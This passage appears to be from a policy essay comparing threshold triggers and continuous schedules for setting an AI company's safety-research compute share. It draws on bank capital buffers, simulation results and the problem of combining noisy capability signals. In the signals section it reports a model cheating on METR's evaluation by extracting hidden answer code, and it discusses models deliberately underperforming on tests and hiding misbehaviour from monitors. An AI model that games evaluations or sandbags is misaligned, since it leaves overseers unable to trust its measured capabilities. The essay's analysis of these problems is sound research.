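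The AI Futures Project also proposes compute floors, which are minimum shares set by law. In its example, companies must use at least 70 percent of all compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, so safety gets at least 25/30, or about 83 percent, of research compute. The floors don't depend on a signal, so their response function is a flat line.

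The group would start the safety floor at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies effectively used it all for capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the floor to something like 25 percent. They would also adjust the floors based on capability measurements. This resembles a schedule, except that regulators would use their judgement instead of a formula.

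Publication makes the safety floor easier to enforce. Auditors would check that companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, instead of deciding whether each project counts as safety research. A company that used compute reserved for safety to do capability research would produce discoveries that its competitors could read. However, companies might keep their best production code out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real systems.

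Gan points out that if safety research turns out to be less productive than hoped, fixed shares keep the dates of new capabilities the same and let the risk rise, while a risk ceiling holds the risk down and lets the delay grow. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk ceiling the better system, partly because fixed shares add most of their delay at low capability levels. But it expects companies to press assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could more easily abuse a system based on judgement than one based on counting compute.

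### The capital buffer for banks

The best-documented precedent for a continuous schedule comes from bank regulation. Banks have to hold capital, meaning funds that can absorb losses, in proportion to their assets weighted by risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, added a countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up while credit is growing too fast and can draw on in a downturn.

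The signal is the credit gap. To calculate it, an authority divides all credit to households and non-financial businesses by GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the buffer is zero while the gap is below 2 percentage points. It then rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the formula for the sloping part:

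buffer = 0.3125 × gap − 0.625

A gap of 6 points therefore gives 1.25 percent. The formula has the same form as Rule B, with a floor of 0, a starting point of 2 and a cap of 2.5. Under the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), authorities set the rate in increments of 0.25 points, so it rises in ten steps instead of continuously.

Authorities review the buffer at least every quarter and announce increases up to 12 months ahead, which gives banks time to raise capital. Reductions take effect immediately so that banks can keep lending in a crisis. Many countries reduced their buffers in 2020, when the pandemic hit.

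The Basel Committee never meant authorities to follow the formula mechanically, and most haven't. In *The countercyclical capital buffer*, Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) surveyed 33 countries for Norway's central bank and found few announced rates that matched the formula. Belgium, Ireland, the United Kingdom and several others set positive rates when their credit gaps were far below zero. France, Germany, Sweden and others set rates below the formula's.

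One reason is that the trend gives extra weight to recent data, so a long credit boom pulls it upwards. Suppose credit is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 140. The gap is 10 points and the buffer is at its maximum. If the boom lifts the trend to 160 and credit then returns to 150, the gap is −10 and the buffer is zero, although credit is the same share of GDP as before. The gap can also widen because GDP has shrunk. Germany uses the previous quarter's value when GDP is lower than a year earlier.

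The signal can still be useful despite these problems. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* concedes that many criticisms have merit but defends the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability across many countries and crises.

Many authorities have since raised the floor by setting a "positive neutral" rate, a buffer that banks hold even when risks seem normal. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counts at least 17 jurisdictions that have adopted or are introducing this approach, with targets between 0.5 and 2 percent. Holding a buffer early helps because some shocks, such as a pandemic, have nothing to do with credit, and because authorities may recognise a growing risk too late to build the buffer in time. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer add that starting early allows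 smaller, cheaper increases.

The cap may also have been too low. Bank of England analysis cited by the Basel Committee suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending.

If a company designing a safety schedule measured the pace of automation against the recent trend, a year of very fast progress would soon look normal. Anthropic's threshold avoids this by using a fixed baseline period. If the company doubted that its signal would rise in time, it could raise the schedule's floor to 12 percent, the share Rule B gives at a reading of 40.

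But the comparison with banks fails in important ways. A bank's buffer is a stock that it builds in good times and uses up in bad ones, whereas the safety share is a flow of work. A company's accumulated safety knowledge is a closer equivalent of bank capital. Authorities release the buffer when a crisis arrives, but a company would need its highest safety share when its AI systems had become dangerous. A safety schedule should therefore probably raise the share quickly and lower it slowly, the reverse of the buffer's timing.

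The Basel Committee could also test its levels of 2 and 10 against many past banking crises, but nobody can test a safety schedule against past losses of control over AI. Credit builds up over years, so 12 months' notice is reasonable for banks, while Anthropic's automation figure rose steeply within six months. A single bank has little influence over national credit statistics, whereas an AI company may itself produce the signal that determines its obligations.

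### Mixed forms

A company can combine a continuous schedule with a threshold trigger. For example, it could use a floor of 12 percent, Rule B's slope above a reading of 40, a cap of 40 percent at 80, and a stop to all capability research at 90. The stop covers a danger that keeps growing after the safety share has reached its cap. But if the freed compute goes to safety research, the share jumps from 40 to 100 percent at the stop, which is a bigger jump than Rule A's. The stop therefore needs all the preparation that a threshold trigger needs.

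Hong Kong's buffer guide is the lower of two figures, according to Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer. The slower figure rises with gaps in credit and property prices. The faster one falls when there is stress between banks or loan quality worsens, so it can bring the buffer down quickly. A safety rule could instead take the higher of two shares, one from a schedule based on automation and one from a trigger based on serious incidents.

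With a ladder of seven 5-point steps, a company could plan every reallocation in advance, as it can with a threshold trigger. A misreading near a step would usually make the share wrong by 5 points instead of 35, but a signal hovering around a step could still move the share up and down repeatedly.

Hysteresis reduces this problem by setting a lower threshold for switching a measure off than for switching it on. Suppose Rule A raises the share at 60 but lowers it only when the signal falls below 50. If the readings are 58, 61, 59, 62, 57 and 49, the rule without hysteresis gives shares of 5, 40, 5, 40, 5 and 5 percent. With hysteresis, the shares are 5, 40, 40, 40, 40 and 5 percent.

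Some bank regulators have similar rules for times when risks seem to be receding without a crisis. Norway doesn't lower its buffer automatically at the first signs of improvement. Before lowering its buffer, Hungary's central bank requires, among other things, that credit growth has slowed for three quarters in a row and that a stress index has stayed below a set level for three months. It worries that if it lowered the buffer by mistake, the 12-month notice period could prevent it from raising the buffer again quickly. A company that had moved its safety researchers to other work could face a similar delay.

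A gap of 10 points between the two levels is enough when readings vary by a few points, but it wouldn't stop the swings in the quarterly example, where raising the share to 40 percent brought the reading down from 64 to 29. To keep Rule A from switching off there, the company would have to set the lower level at 29 or below. The share would then stay at 40 percent until something other than the extra safety work reduced the danger.

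## Comparing the two rules when the signal is accurate

If a company can measure danger exactly, whether it should raise its safety share in one jump or gradually depends mainly on how much each extra percentage point of safety work adds.

### Diminishing returns

Let s be the extra safety share above the base, d the danger, B the benefit of one point of safety work per unit of danger, and c the cost of one point in lost research or revenue. If every point helps as much as the one before, the net benefit is

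d × B × s − c × s = (dB − c) × s

When dB is below c, each extra point of safety share loses more than it gains, so the best extra share is zero. When dB is above c, every point is worth adding, so the company should go straight to the largest extra share it can use. The best rule is therefore a threshold trigger that switches at d = c/B, and any ramp would do worse.

Constant returns probably don't last long in practice, because a safety team starts with its most promising projects. If the benefit instead grows with the square root of the share, the company wants the highest value of

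d × B × √s − c × s

The last point pays for itself when dB / (2√s) = c, so the best share is

s = (dB / 2c)²

This is a continuous schedule, and it has the power-law shape from the previous section. Doubling the danger quadruples the extra share.

Many cases lie between these two. If the benefit is proportional to s^a, the best share is proportional to danger raised to the power 1/(1 − a). That exponent is 2 for square-root returns, 5 when a is 0.8 and 10 when a is 0.9. With an exponent of 10, halving the danger cuts the best share by a factor of about 1,000, so the schedule is close to a trigger. To choose between the rules, a company would need to know how quickly the returns to its safety research fall, which nobody has measured well.

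Even with square-root returns, a trigger can get most of the benefit. Suppose danger, d, ranges from 0 to 1, is equally often at every level, and justifies adding 35 percentage points to the safety share at its maximum. The ideal schedule then adds 35d² points. The table compares simpler rules with this schedule by their net benefit relative to no extra safety work.

| Rule | Share of the ideal net benefit |
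|---|---|
| Ideal curve, 35d² | 100% |
| Two jumps: to 5.6 points at d = 0.2, to 22.4 points at 0.6 | 96% |
| Straight line from 0 to 22.4 points | 96% |
| Straight line from 0 to 35 points | 90% |
| One jump to 15.6 points at d = 0.33 | 89% |
| One jump to 35 points at d = 0.5 | 75% |
| One jump to 35 points at d = 0.75 | 56% |

The best single jump does almost as well as a straight-line schedule that rises to the full 35 points, which gives safety too large a share when danger is low. A second jump recovers most of the remaining loss. The large losses come from jumping too far or at the wrong level, so a trigger's designer has to choose both carefully, even though the differences above are small.

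### The cost of reorganising

Changing the share also disrupts work, because staff have to learn new tasks and teams have to stop experiments halfway. If every change is equally disruptive, whatever its size, small adjustments aren't worth making, and it is again better to change the share in jumps, even with diminishing returns.

In the example above, let d₀ be the danger for which the current share is ideal. Moving to the ideal share for d gains 35 × (d − d₀)² each quarter, measured in points of share. Suppose a reorganisation causes a loss equal to 2 points of share for one quarter, and the company expects the new level of danger to last only that long. A company at d₀ = 0.5, with 8.75 extra points, should then keep its current share until danger rises above 0.74 or falls below 0.26. If it expects the new level to last a year, the gain is four times as large, and it should keep its current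 share only while danger is between 0.38 and 0.62. At the upper limit, the share would jump from 8.75 to about 13.4 points.

A minimum useful size for experiments has a similar effect. If a safety experiment needs a full training run, half the compute may produce almost nothing useful, so the company should either fund the whole run or leave it out. Both considerations favour changing the share in a few large steps over adjusting it daily. They don't justify a single step from 5 to 40 percent unless reorganising is very expensive.

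### Gan's allocation model

The formulas so far treat each level of danger separately, but safety research done today also protects later models. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes this effect in a simulation of one laboratory during a takeoff period. The period, which he takes from the AI Futures Project, begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 over the period.

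Capability rises at the rate

pace = φ(F) × √(r × K)

Here r is the share of compute used for capability research, and K is the total installed compute, which doubles every six months. The factor φ(F) measures how productive research is with AI of capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period because better AI speeds up the work. Progress scales with the square root of r, so halving r slows progress by about 29 percent.

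Safety knowledge, S, grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)]

where s is safety's share of all compute. Half the learning at the 5 percent share needs no dedicated compute, as in Gan's risk-ceiling model. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The hazard has the same two parts as in the risk-ceiling model:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

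The step hazard is measured here per unit of capability gained. The laboratory learns enough to halve the later hazard about every eight months at a 5 percent safety share, and about every five and a half months at 20 percent. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the whole period.

Gan takes his main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, with 50 percent of compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that chance to 40 percent. He also assumes that half the hazard at full speed is state hazard and that three quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability range. Under his formulas, that second half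 takes up the last three months.

Gan says that these are assumptions, and the results show only what follows from them. He treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the main calculations at 25 percent and lower.

### One switch or twelve segments

Gan's regulator wants the lowest probability of catastrophe but limits what customers lose. At the baseline budget, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. In the main comparison, all the extra safety compute is taken from customer services. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share, so every new capability arrives on the same date under every rule.

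| Rule | Most changes of share | Probability of catastrophe | Share of the gain from timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% for safety | 0 | 75.00% | – |
| Best constant share | 0 | 57.68% | 0% |
| One switch | 1 | 52.14% | 83% |
| Six segments | 5 | 51.14% | 98% |
| Twelve segments | 11 | 51.01% | 100% |

All four safety rules place the same burden on customers, so comparing them is fairer than comparing Rules A and B, whose average shares differ. A rule with one switch achieves 5.54 of the 6.67 points that the twelve-segment rule gains over the best constant share. Going from six segments to twelve adds only 0.13 points. Smoothness therefore has no large advantage in this model.

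The amount of safety work matters more than its timing. The best constant share puts 14.8 percent of all compute into safety, or about 23 percent of research compute, and lowers the risk by more than 17 points. With three times the baseline budget, a constant share lowers the risk to 40.91 percent, much lower than the best-timed rule achieves at the baseline. Timing also matters less at high budgets. At six times the baseline, the twelve-segment rule beats the constant share by only 1.17 points when customers pay.

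The switch still has to come at roughly the right time. Gan reports the best rule for each of ten possible switching points. The months in this table come from his formula for when each capability arrives.

| Capability at the switch | Month | Probability of catastrophe | Share of the gain from timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 53.73% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 52.29% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 52.14% | 83% |
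| 0.5 | 15 | 53.63% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 17 | 55.40% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 56.98% | 10% |

Switching two or three months early loses very little of the advantage, while switching near the end loses almost all of it. The segment rules spread this risk over several decisions, which may be the best reason to prefer them when nobody knows the ideal switching point.

At the baseline budget, the compute for safety should come from customers if they can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the takeoff period ends and research no longer needs its share. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research. When customers can never use more than 45 percent, the risk is 54.83 percent with the best constant share, 51.06 percent with one switch and 50.10 percent with twelve segments. One switch still gets about 80 percent of the gain from timing, so the result doesn't depend on taking all the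 compute from customers.

The simulations are most useful for comparing the rules. Gan searches numerically for the best rule of each type. Several starting points lead to the same answers, but he doesn't claim to have proved them optimal. His regulator sees capability and compute use perfectly, so a threshold is never triggered by mistake. The model has only one laboratory and uses a 12-month limit on delay in place of rivals. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), covers competing laboratories.

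### Why the safety share starts high

Gan's best single switch moves the safety share in the opposite direction from Rule A. Safety gets 25.8 percent of all compute until capability reaches 0.3, and 5 percent after that. Its share of research compute falls from about 34 to 9 percent. The twelve-segment rule starts by giving safety more than a third of all compute, then lowers the share in every segment until it reaches the 5 percent floor at a capability of 0.5.

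Safety knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come, so it is more useful than knowledge gained in the last month, which protects against very little. Early safety compute also takes less service away from customers, because each percentage point of compute serves them better as installed compute grows and the AI improves. But in the baseline, a 5 percent safety share adds the same knowledge each month, even though it contains eight times as much compute at the end of the 18 months as at the start.

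However, "early" covers most of the period, since the single switch comes after about 12 months and the floor after about 15. The laboratory does most of its extra safety work before the three months in which most of the danger arrives, but it doesn't finish that work at the first signs of automation.

Gan's equations also give the probability of catastrophe when the share rises with capability, as it would under Rules A and B. If customers make the same sacrifice as before, but safety stays at 5 percent of all compute until capability reaches 0.5 and then jumps to about 29 percent, the probability is roughly 72 percent. If the share instead rises in a straight line with capability, from 5 to about 28 percent, the probability is roughly 66 percent. The ramp does better than this trigger because it starts earlier, but both do much worse than the constant share, which gives 57.68 percent.

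These comparisons are unfavorable to rising schedules because the regulator in the model knows that the takeoff period has begun, how long it will last and how dangerous it will be, so it could set the shares by the calendar. A real company would commit resources to early safety work without knowing whether the danger was near. Tying the share to a signal saves those resources if the danger is far off, but in Gan's scenario it delays the most valuable work.

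There is a condition that can reverse the fall. Gan proves it for the ratio of the safety share to the customer share, and in the customer-funded rules a falling ratio means a falling safety share, because capability research keeps half the compute. While neither share is at a limit, the ratio rises only if safety research becomes more productive fast enough:

growth of safety productivity > (hazard now / hazard still ahead) + ½ × growth of compute − discount rate + ½ × growth of service quality

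Safety productivity is how much knowledge a month of safety work adds at the 5 percent share. For the ratio to rise at all, productivity has to grow by more than about 5.5 percent a month. Compute growth contributes about 5.8 percentage points to this minimum, the discount rate subtracts 0.25, and the two remaining terms can only raise it. If productivity depends on capability, it has to rise more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period. Even then, the ratio must eventually fall, because the remaining hazard shrinks to zero at the end.

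A rise of that size is quite possible in automated research. Gan's baseline assumes that better AI makes capability research ten times as productive but does not change the productivity of safety research. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect some gap, since safety is harder to measure. But the AI Futures Project's case for slowing down late relies partly on capable AI helping with safety research. If safety research sped up even half as much as capability research, its productivity would rise fivefold and the minimum condition would be met. So the case for spending early depends heavily on how much AI can speed up safety research, which is one of the main uncertainties about automated research.

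Gan's baseline makes two other assumptions that favour early spending. It assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as AI becomes more capable, and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If half the early knowledge were useless by the end of the period, and safety productivity also rose threefold, the ratio could rise during part of the period. If the danger continued after the period, the ratio would fall more slowly, but this alone wouldn't make it rise.

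### Growth models in which the share rises

Economists who study whole societies have mostly reached the opposite conclusion about timing. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, argues that a society may come to value safety over growth as it becomes richer, because people who already have plenty gain little from consuming more, while an extra year of life in which to enjoy it becomes more valuable.

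The mathematics is simple in the working version, Jones (2010), *Life and Growth*. The value of a year of life, compared with a year's consumption C, is

v × C^(γ − 1) − 1/(γ − 1)

Here v is a positive constant and γ, which is above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth v × C − 1 times annual consumption. When a year is worth three times annual consumption, doubling consumption raises that to seven times the new amount. Society therefore moves more of its scientists and workers into saving lives. Growth eventually stops in Jones's simplest model, where faster growth directly causes deaths, but only slows in his fuller model, for example from 4 to 1 percent a year.

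Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, applies this reasoning to disasters that could end civilisation. In his model, risk first rises as dangerous technologies spread, then falls as richer people spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the change of priorities in both models as a "pivot to safety".

Whether the safety share rises or falls still depends on people's preferences. In an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019), the share approaches 100 percent if extra consumption loses its appeal quickly. If it loses its appeal slowly and safety work is powerful enough, the share falls towards zero, but the risk keeps falling.

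Gan explains most of the difference between his result and that of the growth models. He gives a unit of customer services the same weight at every date, so services don't become less important as wealth grows. The danger in his model also ends after a fixed period, while the growth models have no end date.

Gan's timescale is closer to that of a company automating its research. Eighteen months of extra income is unlikely to change how much people value life, so the growth models are more relevant to a danger that lasts for decades. They can't be used to determine when, within a year or two, a laboratory should raise its safety share.

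According to the abstract of a newer paper by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), technological stagnation may also be dangerous if risky technology already exists. Faster development can then lower the total risk by bringing safety technology sooner or by making people willing to pay more for safety. For a company, this weakens the case for a rule that slows capability research whenever the signal rises. However, the result concerns how fast technology advances overall, not how a laboratory should divide its compute.

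### Whether a constant share is enough

One could also argue that a company needn't change its share at all. Suppose it spends 5 percent of its resources on safety research now and still spends 5 percent when its AI systems can do the work of human researchers. The safety workforce would then grow along with the capability workforce. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, safety research keeps up with capability research without a larger share.

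Safety research might gain more from automation than capability research. It seems to lack skilled labour more than compute, and some of its theoretical work needs almost no compute. Capability research needs large experiments, so a shortage of chips may hold it back even when labour is plentiful. And a good enough solution to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, might keep working as models improve, while there is always more capability research to do.

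But keeping up in speed isn't enough if the problem also gets harder. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft makes this precise. It gives the hazard as

hazard = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is the output of the economy's consumption sector and H is the output of its safety sector. With fixed shares, both outputs eventually grow at the same rate. Doubling both multiplies the hazard by 2^(ε − β). If ε is 0.4 and β is 0.6, the hazard falls by about 13 percent. If the two values are the other way round, it rises by about 15 percent. A constant share makes society steadily safer only when safety work reduces danger more strongly than growth adds to it. If the two effects are equal, the hazard stays constant, and a catastrophe happens sooner or later.

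No one knows the corresponding numbers for AI, but Gan gives a rough idea of how much a growing workforce could help. In his baseline, safety learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, so a laboratory that keeps this share at 5 percent still faces a 75 percent risk as its compute grows. In a variant, the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of total installed compute, and the same 5 percent share leaves a risk of about 59 percent. Raising the constant share to 14.5 percent in that variant lowers the risk further, to about 35 percent.

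So the argument for a constant share is stronger than the argument for keeping it at 5 percent. A higher constant share gives up some of the benefit of timing but avoids waiting for a signal. Gan tests how much a regulator loses by choosing a constant share before learning how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities, including weaker safety research and knowledge that loses value as AI improves. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, the baseline rule is within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant share an informed regulator would choose from the same list. When safety work does advance capabilities, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because the informed regulator could choose a higher share.

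The risk can be high even though the gap is small. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, both the uninformed and the informed regulator face a nearly 97 percent chance of catastrophe. A constant share also depends on the company keeping to it. Companies now assign most of their human researchers to capabilities, and one that fears being overtaken may well do the same with its AI researchers.

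### Adaptive speed limits

A regulator can also respond to danger by limiting how fast the technology advances, without setting a safety share. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator and a firm that are both unsure whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. The regulator and the firm learn by using more of the technology, which may do irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it gains more than society if things go well or suffers less if they go badly.

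Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps the level of the technology in each period and revises the planned caps as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing at or below the cap and may not exceed it. The caps follow the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

Suppose the regulator allows a level of 10 in the first year. It plans to allow 14 in the second year if tests go well and to stay at 10 if they don't. A firm that privately learns of a serious danger may stop at 8. This can only help the regulator, since a firm that likes risk more than society does would slow down only for a good reason. If the firm has no such information, it goes up to the cap, as the regulator planned.

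Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how much it likes risk. When there is a finite set of possible technology levels, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. They add that the same reasoning covers time for safety research. If the technology can change from harmful to beneficial while people work on the problem, waiting becomes more valuable, and the regulator accounts for this when setting the caps.

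The theorem supports tying policy to evidence instead of a fixed timetable, but it doesn't favour either rule for the safety share. Each cap is a hard limit, much like a threshold, while the caps may rise smoothly or in jumps depending on the evidence. A steady stream of small discoveries would probably produce gradual changes, and one decisive test result could produce a large one. The regulator still has to work out the right path, which requires judgements about danger that the theorem takes as given.

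It also doesn't specify where the compute that a speed limit frees should go. As with the Institute for Progress proposal, safety research might get none of it.

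## Combining several noisy signals

A real company would have to set its safety share from several inexact signals. Those available in 2026 disagree widely, sometimes even when they come from the same test.

### How far the signals disagree

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time skilled people need to do the task. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, as it usually does in METR's method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the figure is 71 hours, with an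 interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours.

A threshold trigger at 24 hours would have gone off unless METR counted cheating as failure. A continuous schedule that added 3 points of safety share for each doubling of the time horizon could have given shares about 14 points apart, depending on which time-horizon figure was used. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

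Estimates of how much faster Anthropic now improves its models also vary. The most thorough is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. The table compares it with two Anthropic system cards, as reported in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and with informal staff polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

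| Evidence | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Staff polls | About 12 times |

The polls are the outlier, but in them staff estimated their own productivity, while the other figures concern how fast models improve. If progress grows with the square root of research labour, even a true 12-fold gain in productivity would make progress only about 3.5 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had answered with little effort.

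METR's estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

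### Four kinds of error

A reading can be wrong because of random error, bias, saturation or a change of definition. Averaging several readings reduces only random error, which makes some readings too high and others too low. Bias shifts them all in the same direction. If n readings share the same bias and have independent random errors with a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of their average is

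√(bias² + σ²/n)

Suppose σ is 8 points and the bias is 5. A single reading has a typical error of 9.4 points. Averaging four readings reduces the error to 6.4, and averaging 100 reduces it to 5.1, but no number of readings can reduce it below 5. If the bias makes every reading too low, Rule A doesn't raise the share until the true level is 65, and Rule B sets the share 3.5 percentage points too low along most of its slope.

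METR's benchmark estimate could be biased. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the benchmarks cover easily verified tasks, which might exaggerate the real improvement. It also reports that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct either problem.

A test is saturated when it can no longer register an increase. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Stanford HAI (2026) found that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months. If the signal in the running example could not go above 55, Rule A would never raise the share, and Rule B would leave it at 22.5 percent however dangerous the systems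 became.

Counts of incidents can also saturate. Anthropic's system for reviewing past agent activity flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If 50 is roughly what the staff can handle, they would still see about 50 cases even if misbehaviour tripled.

A signal can change just because its definition did. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku system card because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. A company that entered both figures in its rule would raise the safety share as if progress had sped up between the two reports. A smaller change in definition can have a larger effect. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, but Mint reports that AI led or collaborated in more than 90 percent,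 a figure that also counts the next level down on the same scale.

Definitions also affect whether METR's estimate amounts to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. According to Infobae, METR attributes only about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also compares current progress with a period that ended in October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to 2018 to 2024.

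### The candidate signals

The 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose are a good list of candidates, and they fall into four groups.

| Source of data | Metrics | Some of their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; the same compared with people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; misalignment tests; compute needed for a given performance | Tests saturate, depend on the set-up and may leak into training data; models may recognise them |
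| Surveys | Staff views on productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Answers are subjective, and staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI output; attempts by AI to subvert research | Time spent is a poor guide to output; AI systems may hide misbehaviour |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; distribution of compute; compute's share of research spending; actions that AI may take without approval | The number of researchers also depends on funding and the job market |

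Some of the 14 metrics measure how much of the research AI does, others measure the speed of progress, and others measure whether people can still oversee the work. Averaging them all would therefore not give a more accurate estimate of any one quantity. Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together, and give the example of AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions while its output becomes more defective. Either change alone might be manageable, but together they mean that more high-stakes decisions depend on less reliable work.

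It isn't always clear whether a rise or a fall in a signal is dangerous. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. In that case, a rule that lowers the safety share whenever incidents fall would lower it at the wrong time. The number of human researchers is also ambiguous, because it may hold steady or grow while people remain a bottleneck and fall only once automation is nearly complete.

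### Counting alarms

The easiest way to combine different kinds of signal is to give each its own threshold and count how many have crossed theirs. The company can raise the safety share when any one signal crosses its threshold, when all n do, or when at least k of the n do. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement works like an any-one rule, because either a superhuman AI researcher or a fivefold speed-up is enough to reach it.

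Suppose there are three signals, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm when the danger level has not been reached and a 30 percent chance of a miss when it has. If their errors are independent, a rule that triggers when at least one signal fires has a 27.1 percent chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.9³) and a 2.7 percent chance of a miss (0.3³). The error rates for other rules can be calculated in the same way.

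| Rule | False alarm | Missed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 10% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 2.7% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| All three | 0.1% | 65.7% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 3.1% |

Requiring two of three signals reduces both misses and false alarms compared with using one. Requiring two of five makes misses much rarer and still gives fewer false alarms than one signal. Triggering on any one signal becomes less practical as signals are added. With ten such signals, it would give a false alarm 65 percent of the time.

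These figures depend heavily on independence. Suppose that when the danger is real, there is a 20 percent chance that a shared fault blinds all three signals, for example because the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. To keep each signal's total chance of a miss at 30 percent, let each miss 12.5 percent of the time when there is no shared fault. The any-one rule then misses

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2 percent

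of the time instead of 2.7 percent. Two of three misses 23.4 percent, only slightly more than before. The advantage of listening to every signal has almost disappeared, and adding a fourth or a tenth signal with the same weakness would barely help.

Signals about automated research are likely to share faults. Claude rated the tasks in Anthropic's automation index, and AI systems also do much of the monitoring that produces the company's incident counts. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor its metrics. They could catch mistakes in the company's analysis, but if they all start from the same internal records, they may miss the same gaps. A company could make the errors more independent by combining sources that fail for different reasons, such as a benchmark, an audit of finished research and a record of compute use.

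Counting alarms suits a threshold trigger because the result is yes or no. It can also raise the safety share in steps. With five signals, the share could start at 5 percent and rise by 7 percentage points with each alarm, reaching 40 percent with all five. But counting discards information, because a reading just over its threshold counts as much as one far above it.

### Averages and weighted indexes

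A continuous schedule needs to know how high the signals are, so an average is a more natural input. Each signal first has to be on a common scale, such as the 0 to 100 of the running example. If n signals each have a random error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

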